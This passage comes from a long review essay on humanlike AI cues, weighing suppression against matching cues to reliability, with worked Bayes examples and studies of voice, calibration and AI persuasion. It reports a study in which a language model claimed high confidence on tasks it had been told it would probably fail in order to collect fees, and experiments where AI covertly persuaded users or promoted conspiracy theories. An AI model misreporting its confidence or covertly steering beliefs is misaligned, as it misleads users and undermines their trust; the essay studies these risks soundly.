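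Under such a rule, the developer of a screen reader for blind people could easily defend a clear, expressive voice, but it would be much harder to defend giving a tax assistant an invented childhood in Shanghai. It is hard to decide what counts as a benefit. If it is enough that users like a feature and come back more often, companies can justify almost anything, including the features that worry supporters of suppression most. The rule would restrain companies only if they had to show some other benefit, such as fewer mistakes, and someone outside the company checked.

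A common objection is that people enjoy novels and films without being fooled, and will learn to enjoy humanlike AI in the same way. The Philosophy News essay replies that a film has a clear beginning and end and isn't tailored to the viewer, whereas a chatbot adapts to each user and can continue indefinitely. This is a good argument against humanlike companion chatbots, but a weaker one against a pleasant voice that reads out the weather.

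### Mistaken identity or misplaced trust?

The ring modulator would mainly keep people from mistaking a machine for a person. If it were common and people recognised it, they would know within a second or so when an honest company was using a machine to call them. It would also prevent trust that depends on that mistake, as when someone follows instructions because they seem to come from the president.

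The modulator would do much less for someone who already knows that Maya is software. It changes the texture of her voice but keeps the pace, melody and words, so she would still say warmly that cooked rice will "definitely" keep for ten days. There is also a tension in the case for suppression, because if knowing that a voice is artificial does not protect people, a sound that mainly gives them that knowledge will not either.

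A flat voice and plain wording address misplaced trust more directly, because they remove the warmth itself. But a system with no name, no "I" and no emotion can still print a false statement such as "Cooked rice keeps for ten days." Ghosh and colleagues argue that chatbots also gain authority by giving a single answer that looks complete, and machine-like wording would not change that.

If a harsh voice makes people trust a system less, they will follow fewer of its right answers as well as its wrong ones. If they cannot tell which are which and the system is usually right, most of the answers they stop following will be right. Any cue that is the same for every answer has this limitation.

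## The case for matching cues to reliability

A cue that changes with the quality of the answer avoids this limitation. Supporters of matching therefore want to make cues informative rather than remove them, and they object to cues that raise trust whether or not the answer is reliable.

Liao and Sundar call a cue "warranted" if it meets three conditions. The developer must use it honestly, it must reflect something that makes the system worth trusting (such as accuracy), and the people who see it must trust the system about as much as they should. An honest cue can still fail the last condition. In their hypothetical example, a health app suggests a diagnosis and shows which symptoms led to it. A doctor can check that reasoning, but a patient who can't may assume that an app that shows its reasoning must be good at diagnosis. The explanation is therefore warranted for the doctor but not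 for the patient.

Developers could test a cue by changing the system behind it, an idea that Liao and Sundar take from Jacovi and colleagues. If users trust an app just as much after it switches to a less accurate model, its cues are not helping them judge how reliable it is.

Ibrahim and colleagues also want models to convey their uncertainty accurately, so that users can decide when to rely on them. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that developers should make calibration a primary target when they train and evaluate models.

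### How much an assured tone should count

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. It sounds confident in 90% of its right answers (720) and 85% of its wrong ones (170). The chance that a confident-sounding answer is right is therefore 720 out of 890, or 80.9%. That is barely above the assistant's overall accuracy of 80%, so a confident tone should hardly change how much someone who knows its overall record trusts an answer.

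Now suppose it sounds assured in only 30% of its wrong answers. The same tone becomes much more informative:

| | Assured in 85% of wrong answers | Assured in 30% of wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers that sound assured | 720 | 720 |
| Wrong answers that sound assured | 170 | 60 |
| Chance that an assured answer is right | 80.9% | 92.3% |
| Chance that any other answer is right | 72.7% | 36.4% |

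The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the cue = odds before × (share of right answers with the cue ÷ share of wrong answers with the cue)

The odds start at 4 to 1. In the first case, the ratio in brackets is 0.90 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06, which raises the odds to 4.24 to 1. In the second case, the ratio is 3, which raises the odds to 12 to 1. This ratio is one way to measure cue validity. Even a pleasant voice has a ratio of exactly 1 if it is the same for every answer, so it should leave the user's estimate at 80%.

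A person who follows only the assured answers misses 80 right answers whether or not the tone is informative. They avoid 140 wrong answers if it is, but only 30 if it is not.

Making the assistant sound less assured across the board would not help users tell right answers from wrong ones. If it sounded assured half as often, in 45% of right answers and 42.5% of wrong ones, an assured answer would still be right 80.9% of the time. The main objection to suppression is that a uniformly flat or tentative manner removes a signal that could have been useful.

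### Cues that can change from answer to answer

Phrasing is the easiest cue to match. *MetaFaith* (2025) includes prompts that instruct a model to match its tone and wording to its confidence in each answer. One prompt allows fillers such as "uh" and "I guess", but only if they reflect real doubt. The code in *EUDAIMONIA* forbids fake hesitations, but supporters of matching would call an "uh" fake only if the system produced it regardless of its confidence. A spoken assistant could also slow down or sound more tentative when its confidence is low.

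Training can move a model towards the second column of the table. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a small model, Llama-3-8B, originally reported high confidence in its right answers and in many of its wrong ones. After calibration training, it reported low confidence in many of those wrong answers. The drawback was that it also became somewhat more cautious about its right answers.

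An assistant could also show a link only when it has found a page that supports its answer, and say so when it has found none. A link under every answer, whether or not the page supports it, would be as uninformative as Maya's voice.

### Faces, names and fixed voices

A face, a name and the basic timbre of a voice normally stay the same throughout a conversation. A designer could vary them, for instance by using one voice for answers with a source and another for answers without. But people may not like the result, as with the robot whose eyes changed colour to show what it was doing.

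If such a cue stays fixed, it could still help people choose between systems. In *Humanizing Machines*, Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) argue that designers should adjust the combined strength of a system's humanlike cues to match its competence. A basic chatbot might get a simple cartoon avatar, and a more capable one a realistic face. They warn that people often feel uneasy with a system, or reject it, when it looks more capable than it is.

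Matching the realism of a system's face to its reliability has two weaknesses. A general-purpose assistant may be excellent at grammar and poor at tax law, and one face cannot match both. Developers of unreliable systems can also use realistic faces, so a realistic face would indicate reliability only if those developers chose not to.

Liao and Sundar call an app's sleek design and its use of a chatbot irrelevant cues because neither reflects the model's quality. They accept that developers often need such features for other reasons. If the features lead to overreliance, developers should tone them down for new users, add a reminder that the design doesn't indicate quality, or direct attention to something more informative.

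Under the matching view, how to treat a fixed cue depends on how much it misleads people. LSE's *How far should we trust the voice of AI?* (2025) describes research by Anuschka Schmitt, who found that people overestimate a system's abilities more when its voice is more lifelike. Where that happens, supporters of matching have much the same reason to weaken the voice as supporters of suppression. But they can keep a name that users enjoy if it doesn't affect what users believe.

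### Trust in the assistant and trust in its maker

Accuracy is only part of what makes an assistant worth trusting. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that trust is justified when a person's evidence gives them good reason to think the assistant is trustworthy. They say both the assistant and its developer must be competent and aligned with the user's values and interests.

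They imagine a user who thinks of an assistant as a friend that books holidays to suit them, when its developer has designed it to favour hotels and airlines that pay for access. The assistant could get every fact about a hotel right and say "definitely" only when its confidence was justified. The user would still be wrong to trust its recommendation, and matching its phrasing to its accuracy would not reveal the bias.

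This case is less clear under other accounts of trustworthy AI. Mitja Kara summarises one by Simion and Kelp, in which a system is trustworthy if it reliably fulfils its intended function within ethically acceptable limits. The holiday assistant may be doing what its developer intended, so whether it is trustworthy depends on where those limits lie.

Manzini and colleagues therefore look for evidence in three places: the design of the assistant, the practices of the company that makes it, and oversight by outsiders such as auditors and regulators. They accept some humanlike features. A friendly manner might make a child more willing to work with an AI maths tutor, and they consider this acceptable if it does not mislead the child about the tutor's competence or aims.

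Stamatiou and Karakonstantis argue in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?* that it is a mistake to talk of trusting such systems at all. Manzini and colleagues accept that an AI system lacks the motives and commitments that trust between people involves, but reply that people can trust it indirectly, by trusting its makers. The choice of cues depends little on who is right, because a misleading voice can lead someone to follow bad advice whether or not we call their attitude trust.

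### Can a system's confidence pick out its mistakes?

Matching cues to reliability is impossible if nothing inside the system distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, and good calibration does not guarantee such a distinction. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a system that is right 60% of the time and labels every answer "60% sure". The system is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help users decide which answers to follow.

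Matching requires discrimination, which means having higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. Researchers often measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Yona and colleagues report that published scores for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. The assistant in the table scores 0.525 in the first case and 0.80 in the second, so the second case is realistic, at least for a system whose wording conveys all of its internal confidence. Many of the published scores come from older models such as GPT-4.

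Scores in this range are too low for a system to remove its mistakes by staying silent when unsure. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that was wrong 25% of the time and scored 0.71. To cut its errors to 5%, it would have had to withhold 52% of its right answers. They propose that models hedge uncertain answers instead, much as a doctor distinguishes a diagnosis from a hunch.

They propose "faithful uncertainty", in which a model's wording reflects how likely the model is to give the same answer if asked again. This is easier than matching wording to the truth, because it depends only on the model. But a model that answered "ten days" every time someone asked how long cooked rice keeps could faithfully use the word "definitely" and still make people ill. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think that only better knowledge will remove them. For users, however, the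 value of "definitely" depends on how often the answer is true, so developers also need to check confident answers against the facts.

### Will people read the signal correctly?

A phrase that accurately reflects a system's reliability doesn't help users who misread it. *Trust in AI* (2024), a review, lists interpreting cues correctly as one requirement for using them to judge a system accurately.

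Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, showed speakers of seven languages phrases an AI might use and asked how likely the AI seemed to think its answer was correct. The ranges people gave for each phrase were on average 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the most doubtful phrases than most of the other groups, and Japanese speakers read less into the most confident ones. Each language had only seven to ten usable participants, and the phrases differed between languages, so some of the variation may come from the wording.

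Percentages are less vague but have their own problems. Terranova and colleagues compared four ways of measuring a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions and found that the percentages it stated were the worst calibrated. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that people may put too much trust in a precise number even when it is well calibrated on average. A reason may be more useful than a number or a hedge, and *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) recommends that models explain why they are unsure. For example, "It depends how quickly you cooled the rice" gives a cook something to check that "I'm 60% sure" leaves out.

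*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test of matching. The researchers showed people answers from older models, worded to express low, medium or high confidence. They then kept only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these judgments, people distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people who had read the models' ordinary explanations did.

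But participants did not choose more accurate answers. The multiple-choice questions were hard, and most participants didn't know enough to correct an answer they doubted. When participants across these experiments rejected the model's choice, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning seems to help most when the user can check another source. The study also selected its matching cases afterwards, so no participant had the chance to learn that a system's wording was dependable.

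Some users may prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues reply that an assistant can hedge unobtrusively by flagging a single date or line of code and leaving the rest unhedged.

### What makes a signal costly to fake

A developer that earns money whenever people use its system can gain by making it sound more confident than it should. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this as a game between a user and an AI agent. The agent reports high or low confidence in a task, and the user either pays it a fee to do the task or does it herself. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails, so bluffing can hurt it only by damaging its reputation.

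The two-round version of the game provably has no equilibrium with honest reporting. If the user believed every report was honest, she would blame a failure on bad luck. The agent could then claim high confidence in a task it expected to fail, collect the fee and keep its reputation for honesty.

Suppose a task is worth $100 to the user, doing it herself costs her $25 of effort, and the agent's fee is $10. She keeps $75 if she does it herself, so paying the agent makes sense only if its chance of success is above 85%. With the informative tone in the table, tasks on which the agent sounds assured succeed 92.3% of the time, so she hands them over. With the uninformative tone, such tasks succeed only 80.9% of the time, so she does everything herself and the agent earns nothing. Bluffing can therefore hurt developers as well as users, but a developer that cares mainly about this month's fees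 may bluff anyway.

Arghal and colleagues also put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it had been told it would probably fail. They calculate that its reports eliminated 68% of the gains from delegation. Most of this loss came from information missing from the reports, so even a user who understood the agent's incentives could not recover it. The game gave the model a direct incentive to win fees. An ordinary assistant may not have that incentive, but its developer often does, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that human raters' preference for confident answers can push training in the same direction.

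Liao and Sundar base their answer on the theory of costly signals, which explains how animals and people can communicate reliably despite having reasons to deceive. A signal stays reliable if sending it is too hard for those who lack the quality it indicates. Liao and Sundar recommend that the industry favour "expensive" cues, such as thorough documentation and certification by established review boards, though they worry that the expense could shut out small companies.

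An expensive signal is hard to fake, however, only if it costs more, on average, for a bad system to obtain than for a good one. Suppose an independent audit costs $1 million and passing it brings in $2 million of extra income. An accurate system has a 90% chance of passing and an inaccurate one has a 10% chance. The accurate system's developer gains $0.8 million on average by applying, while the other loses $0.8 million, so only the first has reason to apply. Now suppose a beautiful avatar also costs $1 million but brings in $2 million regardless of accuracy. Both developers will buy one, so users can't use it to judge which system is accurate.

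An audit certificate describes the whole system, so it cannot show which answers are right. To make "definitely" costly to fake, the developer has to lose something when a confident answer is wrong. A refund would not be enough. If an agent with a 20% chance of success claims certainty to get a $10 task, it still earns $2 on average after refunds, while an honest report would have earned nothing. If the developer also had to pay the user $5 for each failure after such a claim, the same false claim would lose $2 on average. An agent with a 92.3% chance of success would still earn almost $9 on average.

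Links work differently because they are easy to add but also easy to check. A developer that adds misleading links risks its reputation if enough users open them.

Developers can also penalise overstatement during training. *ConfTuner* (Li, 2025) adapts the Brier score, which penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a model has a 60% chance of being right and reports 60%, its average penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If it reports 90%, the penalty rises to 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. Reporting the true probability always gives the lowest average penalty, so training rewards the model for doing so.

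The developer still decides whether to train a model this way, and users cannot see whether it has done so. Manzini and colleagues argue that companies' own assurances are not enough where commercial goals conflict with users' interests, and that outside bodies need to check them.

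## The case for keeping humanlike cues

People want AI systems to be reliable, but they may also want them to be easy to use and pleasant to talk to. Some researchers think this is enough reason to keep a humanlike manner, even if it doesn't help people tell which answers are right.

### Access and choice

Reeves and Nass defended humanlike machines as easy to use. Peter, West and Riemer (2025) make a similar case about access in *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans*. They expect chatbots to bring complicated information, such as legal and public health advice, to more people by fitting each explanation to the reader's level. A chatbot could also act as a Socratic tutor, teaching by asking questions. They add that language models are now so humanlike in conversation that calls to stop anthropomorphising them "will fall flat".

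Most of these benefits come from the conversation itself, so a system with no name, face or warm voice could provide them too. It could explain a tenancy agreement in simple words and answer questions about it. A persona is easier to justify for the tutor, because it has a role to play. However, Peter and colleagues don't defend every humanlike feature. They worry that a companion chatbot could casually recommend products to someone who trusts it. They suggest requiring companies to disclose a rating of how humanlike their systems are, which lawmakers could use to set limits for different uses and age groups.

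A name or a cheerful tone is easier to defend as a matter of choice, because people prefer different manners. Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, argue that users should be able to adjust an assistant's personality, since they want different things from it for different tasks. Even the strict code in *EUDAIMONIA* leaves adults some choice over such features. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that humanlike design affects trust and engagement differently around the world, so a single worldwide rule about manner would suit some places better than others. A good voice may also matter to blind users more for access than for taste.

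### When users set the personality

Jayasiriwardene and colleagues gave 60 people a chatbot with eight sliders for traits such as politeness, liveliness, helpfulness and submissiveness. Each participant discussed three invented problems with it: a looming deadline, a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich, and a team that worked poorly together. Participants set all eight sliders before each conversation and could move one after each reply.

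The settings people chose depended on the task and on their tastes. For the deadline, 47% ended up with a lively, engaging partner and 38% with a plain assistant that was very helpful but low on most other traits. For the nightmare, 58% settled on a more thoughtful and supportive partner. Some participants liked a "rough and honest" chatbot because it sounded more like a friend, while others found the same bluntness unpleasant. A rule that imposed either warmth or flatness on everyone would have overridden many of these choices.

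Participants' trust in AI in general averaged 3.57 before the study, and their trust in the chatbot averaged 3.85 afterwards. This does not show that control increases trust, because the two scores measure trust in different things and no comparison group used a chatbot with a fixed personality. Participants may simply have trusted this chatbot more than they trust AI in general. A quarter of participants said that moving the sliders made little difference.

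The sliders did not make the chatbot better informed, so if control does increase trust, the increase is unrelated to accuracy. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues did not test participants on right and wrong answers, so their study cannot show whether people who design their own assistant follow more of its mistakes. They attribute part of the trust to the chatbot's humanlike manner and warn that such trust can be misplaced.

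### Is any presentation neutral?

Supporters of humanlike cues can also object that removing them may only replace one trust cue with another. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) describes the "machine heuristic", the idea that people see a machine as more objective, accurate or impartial than a person. Sundar, who wrote the matching proposal with Liao, is one of the researchers behind this idea. If the idea is right, people might hear a robotic voice say that rice keeps for ten days and treat the claim like an instrument reading. Plain text might look official, and a terse answer might sound certain because it leaves out any doubts.

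Even a display meant to inform people can affect their trust. *Neural Transparency* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants saw a visualisation of the personality of a chatbot they had customised. They later rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 on average, compared with 5.13 among participants who had not seen the visualisation, but they felt no more confident about predicting its behaviour. This evidence is weak because only about 80 people took part and trust changed by similar amounts in both groups during the study.

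Little evidence suggests that seeming like a machine makes an AI much more persuasive. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that an AI could weaken belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought it was human. Nobody in these studies heard a robotic voice, so we can only guess how one would affect trust.

Designers cannot avoid choosing a presentation by removing humanlike cues, because a robotic voice has effects too. Anyone who wants one has to defend those effects as well as criticise those of the voice it replaces. But some presentations are still better than others. Similarly, no order of names on a ballot is neutral, since someone has to come first, yet election officials can still refuse to let the governing party choose the order.

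Designers can compare voices in the same way. Suppose an assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. People who hear a warm voice follow 60 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, while people who hear a robotic voice follow 56 and 6. Both voices affect which answers people follow, but the robotic one prevents nine mistakes and loses only four right answers. With other numbers, the warm voice could be the better choice.

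The objection also leaves the ring modulator's main purpose intact, since a buzz can identify a machine whatever it does to people's trust.

### Do facts matter more than manner?

Another argument for keeping humanlike cues is that people are persuaded mainly by the information an AI gives them, so making it less friendly would protect them very little. Several large experiments since 2024 bear on this claim because they varied the information in an AI's arguments separately from its style.

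In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for candidates in real elections and concluded that the models persuaded people with facts and evidence, not sophisticated psychological techniques. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) gives the results. Among more than 2,300 Americans, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. When the researchers barred the model from using facts, it became much less persuasive.

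*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a larger British study, compared persuasive strategies directly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Each model received one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values, or to supply facts and evidence. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and one told to supply information moved them by 10.6. Moral appeals moved opinions less than the basic instruction did. Giving the model personal details about the user added less than one point.

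Conspiracy theories are a harder test because believers have often resisted correction. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief by about 20% among 2,190 believers, and that the effect lasted at least two months. For *Just the Facts*, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out which mattered. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the AI.

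| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts was clearly worse than the ordinary one. The AI that was told to inform is the best test of warmth, because it used much less rapport but about as much evidence. Its success suggests that friendliness did not cause most of the effect. However, the estimate is uncertain enough that the ordinary version's extra rapport and persuasive intent could together have contributed as much as 3.7 points, about a third of the effect.

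In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI against human persuaders, including world-champion debaters. The AI moved opinions on British policies 4.6 points further than the elite debaters. The researchers then made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater, which cut its average message from 294 words to 55. The AI became 4.2 points less persuasive, and its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

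Participants rated the slower AI as more humanlike, but this did not make up for the drop in checkable claims, from about 37 per conversation to 12. Emphatic wording did not explain the AI's original advantage either, since it used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, though it also hedged less. But the restriction did not perfectly isolate the effect of information, because people also enjoyed talking to the slower AI less and felt less well understood.

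These studies all found that information matters, but the best way to prompt a model may vary. Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and report that their findings on information-based prompts contrast with those of the two 2025 studies.

### When facts act as a cue

The importance of facts is less reassuring because people also respond to false claims. In the contest with debaters, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

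Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add a little weight, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people might take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If the third reason is right, the number of arguments is itself a presentational cue, like references to unnamed experts that make an answer look well supported. The experiments would then show that one kind of cue is more persuasive than another, as well as showing that content persuades.

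More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. In the 2025 British study, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to supply information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions would make inaccurate claims 30% of the time, against an average of 16%. In the election experiments, models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

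The models probably made false claims as a side effect of being asked for more facts. Telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both 2025 studies, told 404 Media in *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections* that a model starts with accurate facts and eventually runs out.

For political persuasion, checking a model's claims would probably protect people more than changing its tone, which is a real point in favour of keeping humanlike cues. But this may not apply to ordinary questions. These experiments used typed conversations, often several minutes long, which gave the AI time to build a case. An answer like "Cooked rice keeps for ten days" is a single claim without evidence. A listener who knows nothing about food safety has little to judge it by except how it sounds, much as the voters most swayed by candidates'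 looks were those who knew little else about them.

### What users consent to

People who choose Maya's warm voice have not necessarily agreed to let it make them believe more of what the assistant says, and they can hardly agree to that effect if they don't notice it.

One reply is that unnoticed influence may be weak. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers had 3,160 people use a chatbot platform for four weeks so that they would come to know and trust it. For some participants, it then spent eight weeks covertly promoting a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much opinions vary between people). A single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers explain that persuasive conversations rarely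 arise naturally. But people hear a voice in every conversation, whatever the topic, so the experiment provides little evidence about a voice's unnoticed effects.

Telling people about an influence does not always remove it either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.2% of participants picked a sponsored product when a chatbot promoted it, compared with about 22% when sponsored products appeared in search results. The figure was still 55.5% when the products had a "Sponsored" label and participants were warned that the chatbot would promote some of them. These participants may have recognized the sales pitch and liked the products anyway, in which case their consent was real, or they may have been unable to correct for an influence they knew about.

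A company could make consent more meaningful by telling users how a voice affects them. "People who use this voice accept more wrong answers" would be more useful than "This voice is artificial", provided the company had tested that claim. Even then, consent covers only the person who gives it. Someone who phones a bank hears the voice the bank chose, and a user who never opens the settings gets the default.

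The other objection is that people may prefer a system that serves them badly. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked people to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others. In the first of four experiments, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. People rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. But when the researchers pooled all four experiments and included only conversations in which the AI had followed its instructions, people gave higher ratings to the AI that argued against the theory.

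A supporter of humanlike cues could answer that developers should make AI systems more truthful while keeping the cues. Costello and colleagues' experiments give this some support. When they told the model to use only accurate claims, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, while its ability to argue against them hardly changed. But it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out context.

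The argument from user choice is strongest for things users can judge themselves, such as whether they enjoy Maya's voice. They cannot tell whether the voice makes them accept more wrong answers, because they do not know which answers are wrong or what they would have believed with a different voice. Finding out requires an experiment comparing many users, which the company that chose the voice can run much more easily than users can.

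## Whether a humanlike voice, name and manner raise trust

Most experiments comparing a humanlike system with a plainer one measured how much people said they trusted the system. Only a few included answers the researchers knew to be wrong, and those used text, so there is better evidence about chatty text than about voices like Maya's.

### Early experiments

Early results mostly suggested that humanlike cues raise trust. In a 2014 study by Adam Waytz and colleagues, people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, Iris, and a voice than when it had neither. *Believing Anthropomorphism* describes several other studies. In one, people trusted an avatar more when it had a synthetic voice. In another, pairs of people cooperated better when a synthetic voice read out their messages than when they had only text. People also invested more money in a system with a standard southern English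 accent than in one with a regional accent such as Liverpool's, but only when the system gave good returns.

Michelle Cohn and colleagues had people ask what looked like a language model 20 set questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking. They found that a synthetic voice made the answers seem more accurate.

The voice had its largest effect on answers about health. But it did not change how risky people thought a mistake would be, whether they planned to check the answer elsewhere, or how trustworthy they found the system overall. It made the system seem only slightly more humanlike, by less than one point out of 25.

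When the system called itself "I" instead of "the system", its answers about medication seemed more accurate and less risky, but its answers about careers seemed less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" made the system sound like an expert on medication but made its career advice sound like a personal opinion.

The experiment did not compare right answers with wrong ones, so it cannot show whether the voice made people believe mistakes. Cohn and colleagues still recommend using a voice only when the model's confidence in its answer is high, or otherwise adding audible signs of doubt. They also suggest that the extra trust could be useful, for example in helping patients follow a treatment plan.

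### The ten-country study

Set questions leave out much of what makes a conversation feel human. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, published in December 2025 by Robin Schimmelpfennig and three colleagues at Google, describes a study in which 3,500 people in ten countries chatted freely with a chatbot running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The conversations lasted about five minutes and covered everyday subjects such as favourite foods and funny cooking stories.

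In the first of two studies, 1,100 people rated the chatbot after talking to it. About 68% found it humanlike, 75% called it conscious, and 80% wanted future systems to be more humanlike. But when they explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They more often mentioned how well the conversation flowed (32%), how well the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how quickly it replied (23%). The percentages for these explanations are rough because a language model sorted them into categories, and even human raters often disagreed about which category fitted.

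The second study was an experiment with 400 people in each of six countries: Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The researchers varied the AI's design and sociability separately. The plain design had a robot emoji, a neutral style and a steady speed, while the humanlike design had a human emoji, a name such as Alex, casual language and pauses of varying length. The less sociable version had a factual manner, while the more sociable version was warm, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

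Both sets of cues made the chatbot seem more humanlike. The table shows how much ratings rose compared with the plainest version, on a five-point scale.

| | Factual manner | Warm, sociable manner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain design | – | 0.18 |
| Humanlike design | 0.21 | 0.386 |

The combined effect, 0.39, was the sum of the two separate effects, 0.18 and 0.21. However, none of this made people think the chatbot was more competent or intelligent.

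To measure trust, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had participants play a game for real money. Each participant started with 100 points, worth $2.50, and chose how many to send to the AI. The researchers tripled whatever the participant sent, and the AI then decided how much to give back. A participant who sent x points and got y points back finished with:

100 − x + y

For example, a participant who sends 40 points keeps 60, and the AI receives 120. The participant finishes with 120 points, or $3, if the AI returns half of what it received, and with 60 points if it returns nothing. Participants gain from sending points only if the AI returns more than a third of what it receives, so the amount they send shows how much they trust it to share.

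People sent almost exactly as much to the most humanlike version as to the plainest one (p = 0.97). If the design made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 97% of the time. A high p-value alone does not rule out an effect, but the experiment was fairly precise, with about 600 people in each group. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that the true average effect was at most about 0.12 standard deviations in either direction. If the standard deviation of the amounts sent were 30 points, for instance, that would be less than four points out of 100.

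Average trust ratings did not rise significantly either. People did write more to the humanlike versions, apparently because those versions wrote more to them.

People who found the chatbot more humanlike also tended to trust it more, as in Cohn and colleagues' experiment. This correlation doesn't by itself show that seeming human creates trust, because people who like technology may rate everything about a chatbot highly, including how human and how trustworthy it seems. The experiment avoids this problem because the researchers randomly assigned who got which version.

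### Brazil and Japan

An average effect of zero can hide opposite effects in different countries. In Brazil, humanlike design made people say they trusted the chatbot more, and made them keener to use it again and more likely to see it as a friend. In Japan, people who got the humanlike design without the warm manner trusted the chatbot less than those who got the plainest version, and were less keen to use it again and less likely to see it as a friend.

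These national differences are less certain than the overall result. The researchers had not planned these analyses, and six countries, three humanlike versions and six survey questions about trust and engagement give 108 comparisons. About five of them would look statistically significant by chance even if the design had no effect. It helps that the Brazilian results all point the same way, but the same people answered all the questions, so their answers are not independent evidence. The Japanese result may also be a reaction to slang and emojis from an otherwise cold chatbot rather than to humanlike AI in general.

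The study has other limits, which its authors mostly acknowledge. A short chat about food gives people little reason to worry about mistakes, and it cannot show how trust develops over months. Participants didn't hear a voice, and because GPT-4o is sociable by default, even the plainest version may have seemed fairly human. The game also measured whether people expected the AI to share money, not whether they believed what it told them, and someone might expect Maya to be generous but still doubt her advice about rice.

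INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* offers a theory that could explain why humanlike cues might fail to raise trust in a game like this. It argues that a name, gender and voice make a system seem capable of choosing its own actions. This may make the system look more able and better intentioned, but it also gives people more reason to fear betrayal, such as the system keeping all the money. The two effects might cancel out, though Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did not test this.

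### False claims about health

Health advice gives people more reason to care whether a chatbot is right. In *Chat but Verify*, Maggie Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. (A different Liao developed the matching proposal with Sundar.) Each person chose a question from a list, and the assistant gave a false answer in either a very conversational style or a less conversational one. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

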